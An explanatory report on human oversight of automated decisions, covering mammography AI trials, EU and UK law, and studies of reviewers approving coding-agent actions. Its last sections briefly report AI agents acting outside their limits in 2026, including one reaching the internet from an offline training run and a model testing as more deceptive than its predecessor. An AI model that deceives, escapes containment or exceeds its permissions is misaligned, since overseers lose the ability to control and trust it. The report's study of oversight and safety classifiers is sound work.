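Even in the "AI alone" strategy, a human panel decided whom to recall. The figure of 246 may be too high, because many of the scans counted in it had been flagged by a radiologist as well as the AI, and the panel might have dismissed more of them if the AI had been the only reader.

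A later analysis of 54,991 women from the trial supports this suspicion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the scans by which readers had flagged them.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
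| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The panels recalled three times as many women because of one radiologist's flag as because of the AI's, but found half as many cancers among them. When both radiologists had flagged a scan and the AI had not, the panels recalled more than half of the women and found one cancer for every 40 women recalled. Following the AI every time would still have been a mistake, because the radiologists found 18 cancers in women whose scans the AI had not flagged.

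The panel caught 19 cancers that double reading would have missed, and it dismissed 1,800 other scans that only the AI had flagged. These figures don't show how many of the 1,800 women had cancer. The 22% rate describes the women whose scans worried the panel most, and the rest presumably had a much lower risk. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that the AI may have picked up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case mistrust need not explain the low recall rate. The researchers planned to check for cancers that appeared later.

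The panels do look inconsistent, though. If they had recalled women flagged by the AI as readily as women flagged by one radiologist, they would have recalled about 180 more. If only 3.4% of those women had cancer, the same rate the panels accepted when recalling women on one radiologist's flag, the panels would have found six more cancers.

A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to think that the Stockholm panels did not miss many detectable cancers. In this study too, an AI sent scans to a panel that included the two readers, including 861 scans that neither radiologist had flagged. The panel recalled 149 of these women (17%) and found ten cancers. That is 1.2 cancers per 100 scans that only the AI had flagged, against 1.0 in Stockholm, where panels recalled a much smaller share. If the Stockholm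 panels had missed many cancers, the German panel should have found clearly more per flag, since it recalled a larger share. But the software, the flagging threshold and the women were all different, and ten cancers are too few for a precise comparison.

All nine invasive cancers that only the German AI found were of a low-risk, usually slow-growing type, and some might never have harmed the women who had them. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. Lehnen and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small to show a reliable difference between the AI and the radiologists.

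Radiologists took the AI more seriously when it contradicted them less often. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied a nationwide German programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Its software had a "safety net", which alerted a radiologist who had judged a scan normal when the AI considered it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers. (The second reader might have caught some of these anyway.)

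The safety net picked out 1.5% of scans, while the Stockholm AI flagged about 5.5%. Rarer alerts are more likely to be right and take less time to consider. The radiologists using the safety net had judged the scans first, and many of them usefully changed their minds. Participants in the heart-sound study were also willing to revise their judgments, but they did worse as a result because their AI had stopped working.

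### MASAI: showing radiologists the AI's answer

The Swedish MASAI trial took almost the opposite approach to ScreenTrustCAD. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 before any radiologist read it. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The control group had ordinary double reading without AI.

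*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had a 44% lower reading workload. Screening can find more cancers partly by finding harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which include those that screening missed.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is about 82 cancers with the AI and 93 without it. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without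 cancer got a correct negative result.

AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, makes the result sound more certain than it is. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. That is still a good result for a method that needed much less of the radiologists' time, and the share of cancers caught improved by a statistically significant amount.

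These radiologists did better when they saw the AI's score and markings, so seeing a machine's answer early can help, but this depends on the answer being right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

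A real screening AI would probably be wrong less often than that. But if the MASAI system began giving low scores to scans that showed cancer, only one radiologist would read each of those scans, and that radiologist would have a reason to expect no cancer.

### When human and AI do worse than the better of the two

Adding a person to an AI often makes the result worse than using the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

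Combining people and AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better to begin with, and worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who know a subject well are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

The first heart-sound block fits this pattern, with an AI that was right 90% of the time and participants who were right 81% of the time with its help. The later blocks do not, because people were better than the AI but did worse with its help than without it. They had little way of knowing they were now better, since the last accuracy figure anyone had given them was 96%. A combination that works well when a hospital installs a system could therefore become harmful without anyone changing how they use it.

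The results from breast screening are more encouraging. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and the AI together detected more cancers than either two radiologists or the AI alone. In a study by Lehnen and colleagues, their AI flagged 89% of the cancers and an average radiologist flagged 77%, while the two together would have flagged 96%.

In most experiments on human and AI decisions, one person sees the machine's answer and decides how much weight to give it. In these screening studies, the person and the AI judged separately, and a fixed rule sent the scan to the consensus panel if either found it suspicious. The AI's answer therefore could not lead a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion at that stage. However, the rule also passes on the false alarms of both. The German AI added 86 scans to the panel's workload for every additional cancer found. A hospital needs enough radiologists to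 look at those scans properly, or the panel will start dismissing them by habit.

### Independent readings, known outcomes and time

A screening programme can use a panel because a woman without symptoms can usually wait some days for a decision. The captain of the Vincennes had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and a tired doctor with a full waiting room may not have much longer. Screening images also stay the same, so a second reader can examine exactly what the first one saw.

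Hospitals also learn about many of their mistakes. If a panel wrongly clears a woman, her cancer will often appear later, and researchers can trace it back to the scan. A court that wrongly detains a defendant doesn't get this feedback. The feedback in medicine is incomplete, because a slow cancer may take years to appear and some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. Still, researchers could randomly assign more than 100,000 women to two ways of reading scans and count the cancers that followed. Nobody could have tested England's exam grades this way, because the exams never took place.

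But interval cancer results arrive slowly. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its interval cancer results were published in January 2026. If a software update made a screening AI worse, a hospital that waited for interval cancers could keep using it for years. Comparing the AI's answers with those of radiologists who have not seen them would reveal a problem much sooner, as the tally of heart sounds suggests.

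Using AI to save on human readings can remove the independent judgement needed to check it. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that in mid-2023 one hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with an AI as an independent reader. If the remaining radiologist still reads without seeing the AI's verdict, the hospital can compare their readings every day. Under the MASAI design, most scans are read by only one person, who already has the AI's score, so there is no independent human judgement to compare with it. A programme using that design could restore the comparison by having two radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the score, and still keep most of the savings.

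## European rules on human oversight

The two main European laws on human oversight are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. The GDPR restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These systems include hiring and lending tools and many medical devices. Both laws give someone the power to reject an output, but that person may lack the time, evidence or encouragement to use it well.

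### Article 22 and credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The refusal of a loan is a standard example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

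Because of the word "solely", an organization can try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it would not reveal how it weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

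The CJEU ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would face a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes, the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU sent the case back to that court to decide whether German law contained a valid exemption, according to the law firm Michalsons.

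The judgment makes a token human reviewer less useful as a legal defence. But how often staff follow a score is weak evidence of whether they think about it. Suppose two banks each reject 95% of applicants with low scores, but only the first bank's staff deliberate. They read every file and usually find that the score was right. At the second bank, staff approve the refusals without reading the files, and the other 5% are existing customers exempted by a marketing rule.

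The right to give one's own view does more to protect deliberation, because it can bring in facts the automated system lacked. For example, a woman whose low score came from someone else's unpaid bill can point that out. However, she must first know about the decision and object to it, and Article 22 does not specify how long the reviewer must spend on her answer or what counts as taking it seriously.

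### Tests in the United Kingdom and Arizona

The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This makes the test for a human decision clearer by focusing on what the human contributed, which a signature does not show. However, the Act also allows more solely automated decisions than the EU does, provided that the person can get an explanation, respond and ask for a human to intervene, so companies have less need to pass the test.

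An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 is narrower but more demanding. Before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Patients don't have to request this review. The law doesn't require it before an approval, which makes sense if wrongly refusing care usually does more harm than wrongly paying for it. The law is hard to enforce because a director who spends ten seconds on a file can still report having used independent judgement.

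### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example for a tool that ranks job applicants |
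|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that it has stopped shortlisting people over 50 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank can make a weak application look better |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position in the ranking |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the tool rejected |
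| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the ranking without losing any applications |

The first three abilities listed in Article 14 support deliberation by helping a person judge whether an output is right, and the last two let that person reject an output or stop the system. But Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to do these things. It sets no minimum time per case and does not require cognitive forcing, in which a person records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

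The captain of the Superjet that hit Mount Salak had nearly everything on this list and still switched off a correct warning. The only danger named in Article 14 is trusting a machine too much, so training based closely on its text could leave out mistakes like his.

The evidence for the duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also mixed. In Skitka's experiments, teaching students about the bias made them follow fewer false instructions but did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. A regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer was biased, because agreeing with a wrong output may be an honest mistake, and for many decisions nobody learns which outputs were wrong.

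### The two-person check

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a system produces 100 false matches, and a trained checker wrongly confirms 20 of them. If a second checker is equally good and the two make unrelated errors, only four false matches get through. If the same lookalikes fool both checkers, all 20 get through. The rule also loses some true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of those, the pair will reject almost 10%. That loss is reasonable if a false match could lead to an arrest.

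Article 14 does not expressly say that "separately" means the second checker must not know the first one's answer. If a deployer lets the second checker see it, the rule may provide little more than another chance to reject the result. The Swedish radiologists read mammograms without knowing each other's decisions, while the second person in Skitka's experiment shared the task and made no measurable difference.

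EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Although a second check may be impractical when a border queue is moving quickly, its expected benefit is high in these areas because a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Application dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed to comply were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers rushed the change through so it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, and that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

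| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market or in use on the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could start using a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding systems that work, but it also gives them a reason to leave poor systems unchanged.

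The amendments also weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

In an online experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

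They recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To simulate work, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate borrowing, they received 100 units of money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

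Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. A group of 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic version. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had actually performed. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Those who used it discriminated against women and Italians. Those who used the fair AI no longer favoured women but were still biased over nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

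The participants didn't follow either version of the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

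But people who mostly decide for themselves can still pass on an AI's bias. Suppose staff fill 100 jobs, each time choosing between a man and a woman, and the AI always recommends the man. If staff choose the man 55 times, men get ten more jobs than women. No single decision would look like blind obedience, so an auditor checking whether staff "rubber-stamp" the AI would find nothing wrong.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so human and machine biases combined instead of cancelling out. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for short, artificial tasks. Real recruiters usually know more about the applicants, though they may also have less time and stronger views.

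The experiment could not test pressure from an employer, because participants had no employer to satisfy. Evidence of this pressure comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who had volunteered. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), says that overseers "often conform" to an AI's biases when these suit the organisation. Interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers cannot show how often this happens. If it is common, the power to override in Article 14 will do little to correct biases that the employer shares.

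### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. The document is not meant as a legal interpretation.

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the expected conditions | Real roads, patients and claimants vary more than designers foresee |
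| It will hand over unusual cases | It may not recognise that a case is unusual |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Its output shapes which options people consider |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | The human may simply accept the output |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of overriding |
| People and machines work better together | Each can add to the other's weaknesses |
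| Operators have suitable means to override | Controls may be slow, unclear or missing |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can make a wrong output convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Subtle faults escape even trained people |
| Operators know what to do | Their employer may never have told them when to intervene |
| They are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency |
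| They have fitting intentions | Targets may reward speed over fairness |

From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the legal power to change the result, but heavy workloads and little guidance made it hard for them to consider or use that power. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

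The doubts about explanations matter for Article 14 because it mentions interpretation tools as a way to help overseers. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS still recommends explanations because other research has found they can reduce overreliance. An institution would need to test its own explanations on cases where the AI is wrong.

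The EDPS uses Robodebt to show what happens when targets give staff the wrong intentions, but it fits less well than some of its other examples. Staff were under pressure to meet targets, but the calculation was unlawful, so even a well-meaning officer who applied it carefully would have produced false debts.

The EDPS suggests treating a system as if it were operating by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, but the organisation would have to apply it before anyone complained. The organisation would then have to show that its staff added something, instead of assuming that they did.

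### Green's case for proof in advance

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

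These policies let governments use controversial algorithms on condition that a human oversees them. Most research, he says, suggests that people cannot oversee them reliably. He argues that the condition therefore makes an algorithm look acceptable without fixing its faults, so governments adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved the output if something goes wrong.

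Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight. If the agency plans to rely on human overseers, it would need evidence that they can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. It would then publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the proposal had passed a public, democratic review.

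This would protect deliberation by moving it to a time when people can still change the system. Publishing England's exam model earlier, for example, would have given outsiders a chance to find the strong pupils it marked down, although they would have had to work quickly.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad, however. The hotline workers in Allegheny County appear to have noticed faulty risk scores, and a minority of judges seem to do better than the algorithm. Green could reply that an agency with good evidence like this would pass his test. His proposal allows human oversight but puts the burden of proof on those who want to rely on it.

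A harder problem is that this burden of proof applies only to the new system. If an agency cannot prove that an algorithm helps, its staff continue to decide as before, and nobody may ever have tested how well they do. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the algorithm. Blocking a useful tool for lack of evidence could itself be premature closure if a small trial would have settled the question. Tests done before approval also cannot catch faults that develop later, as in the heart-sound AI that got worse over time, so an agency would need to repeat them after approval.

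### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, keeps human overseers but designs institutions on the assumption that they may be incompetent or biased. The idea comes from political theory. Voters can reasonably trust a democracy partly because it has courts, elections and limits on office, all of which assume that officials may fail. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

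- Organisations must justify using an automated system.
- Overseers serve limited terms or rotate.
- Several people or bodies share the decision.
- Each institution has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge decisions in court.
- The public can see how the oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

Laux and Green both want a justification in advance, but Laux puts more weight on what happens afterwards. Rotating overseers may stop them from becoming too close to the organisation they check, but it could also remove them just as they learn to recognise the system's errors. Sharing decisions among several overseers helps only if they judge independently.

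In Robodebt, winning at the tribunal left the calculation in place for everyone else, so it matters which body people can appeal to. A right to go to court protects everyone affected only if a ruling can change the general rule.

### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests are poorly suited to requirements like Article 14. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether a person would press it at the right time.

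In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (March 2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Laux, offer a standard for such experiments. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three levels of ambition. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system fails, the next is for the person to detect its errors, and the most demanding is for the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. The pooled results of 106 experiments suggest that many combinations of people and AI would not reach the third level.

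Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among different people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient, a developer looks for a decline in performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the system. In Robodebt, tribunal members corrected individual debts, but nobody both saw the pattern and was willing to stop the scheme. Article 14 mentions monitoring for faults, but its powers to override and stop mainly concern the person using the system.

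One way to test human oversight is to plant cases with known answers. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong outputs and 50 right ones in a reviewer's ordinary work. The reviewer overrides 30 of the wrong ones (60%) and five of the right ones (10%). At those rates, review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the agency should change the review or drop it, unless the errors that review catches are much more harmful than the ones it adds. These estimates are rough because there are only 50 cases of each kind, and the 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

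An agency that tests its reviewers by planting errors can plant only errors it recognises. The officials who ran Robodebt would have marked a debt calculated from averaged income as correct, so a reviewer who rejected it would have failed the test.

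## AI developers in 2026: approving agents' actions and stopping releases

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has run a test much like the planting of threats in airport X-rays. It hid dangerous commands among the routine ones that people approve when they use Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out programming tasks in many steps by itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it changed any file or ran any command.

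Developers make a rarer and larger decision when they choose whether to release a model, keep training it or stop. In August and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work, mostly after agents acted outside their limits.

### What users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully. If ten requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only those ten would approve 99% of all requests. A reviewer who rejected 30 at random would approve 97% and would usually stop none of the dangerous ones.

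About 62% of users have at some point switched off approval requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate program that judges each action before it happens. The post gives most of the figures below, and the rest follow by subtraction.

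| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding a tester's approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

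The testers' own files were not at risk, and people protecting their own work might check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent is more useful to customers if they can leave it running. Every planted command was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones, and the post gives no figure for that.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier handled approval. But nobody assigned users to either method, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

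On 14 August 2026 the classifier became the default for individual and team subscribers. Actions it judges safe go ahead without the user's approval. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user approves each action again, so human review returns in sessions where blocks are frequent. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps.

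Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although people in one test caught about one dangerous command in seven. But reviewers may read requests more carefully when they get three a day than when they get fifty in a session.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposes before starting work. Human judgement is probably more useful on a plan than on a single command, because users can compare a plan with what they want. But many of these rejections may be about taste or design, and a plan that looks safe can still lead to unsafe steps.

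### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more text and actions than its user can follow, and the user has to check them while trying to get a job done, so users start relying on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she argued that operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more of the work.

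The argument combines two effects, and the evidence for them is not equally strong. Results from Anthropic's testers support the first, a loss of attention within a session. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, although people who click quickly also get through more requests, which could explain part of the fall. For the second effect, a lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of AI and on programmers' accounts of their own work. This evidence makes the effect plausible for agents but does not measure it.

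Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval, and a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the next reviewer even less careful. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Anthropic's figures suggest that users are adapting, but partly by switching off approval requests. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users are short of the attention they need to read explanations. A third objection is that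 better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet built models that good. In OpenAI's tests a month later, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, which supports their answer.

### Remedies tested and remedies proposed

Mitchell and colleagues list about twenty remedies. Some have evidence from other kinds of work, but the paper does not test any of them on people who supervise agents. Little such research exists. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of programmers, observes that most work on AI oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

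An exception is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), a three-month study of eight tutors on a German university's statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. They did this afterwards and did not approve anything in advance. Most found the task repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments changed the assistant's behaviour.

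In the ninth week the researchers gave the tutors a new interface. They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' comments. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page where they could share odd cases. They still doubted that their reviews mattered. They had also noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback, because nobody had told them how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to set that standard, because no interface can supply it.

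The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers studied how the work felt, not whether the tutors caught more faults.

| Remedy | Evidence on supervising AI agents or assistants |
|---|---|
| A classifier that blocks dangerous actions | Tested by Anthropic on its own product |
| A filter, and a page for sharing cases | Tried by eight tutors, who liked them |
| Showing reviewers that their comments change the system | Tried once; the tutors wanted it continuously |
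| Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | Proposed; mixed results in other tasks |
| Planting errors to check reviewers | Proposed as a routine; Anthropic used it once to measure testers |
| Reviewing related actions in batches | Proposed |
| Breaks, rotation and practice without AI | Proposed |
| Reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Proposed |

A company could plant errors and require a break or retraining for any reviewer who misses one. At the rate Anthropic found, this rule would have sent 910 of its 1,053 testers to a break or retraining after a single planted command, so a company would have to make the review easier before it could usefully enforce the rule. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that records of reviewers' performance could become workplace surveillance.

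### Who advises and who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two danger levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

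OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is the only veto in the framework, and the decision procedure does not require the board to use it before a release.

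OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. For major releases, the company promises to publish test results and its own reasons, with redactions if necessary. It does not promise to publish what the group recommended, so outsiders might never learn if leadership overruled the group.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

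Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies more on publication. The company publishes Risk Reports that assess the danger from its models and explain why it decided to continue, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In some circumstances, outside experts must also see the reasoning with few or no redactions and review it publicly, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the policy.

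A stricter rule applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must then both approve. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without them, but it requires a public acknowledgement rather than this kind of approval. Both rules address the risk that a company will end a safety discussion too easily by arguing that someone else will do it anyway.

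### The pauses of August and September 2026

| Made public | Decision | Trigger | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows development of its Astra model | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Release began in early September |
| 18 August | OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in some training | The Astra tests and an attack by its agents | OpenAI strengthened its test environments and monitoring |
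| 31 August | Anthropic reveals a pause in some training | Two incidents reported in late July | Training resumed after several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI stops tool-using work with its top models | An agent reached the internet from an offline training run | OpenAI would resume once confident in new safeguards |
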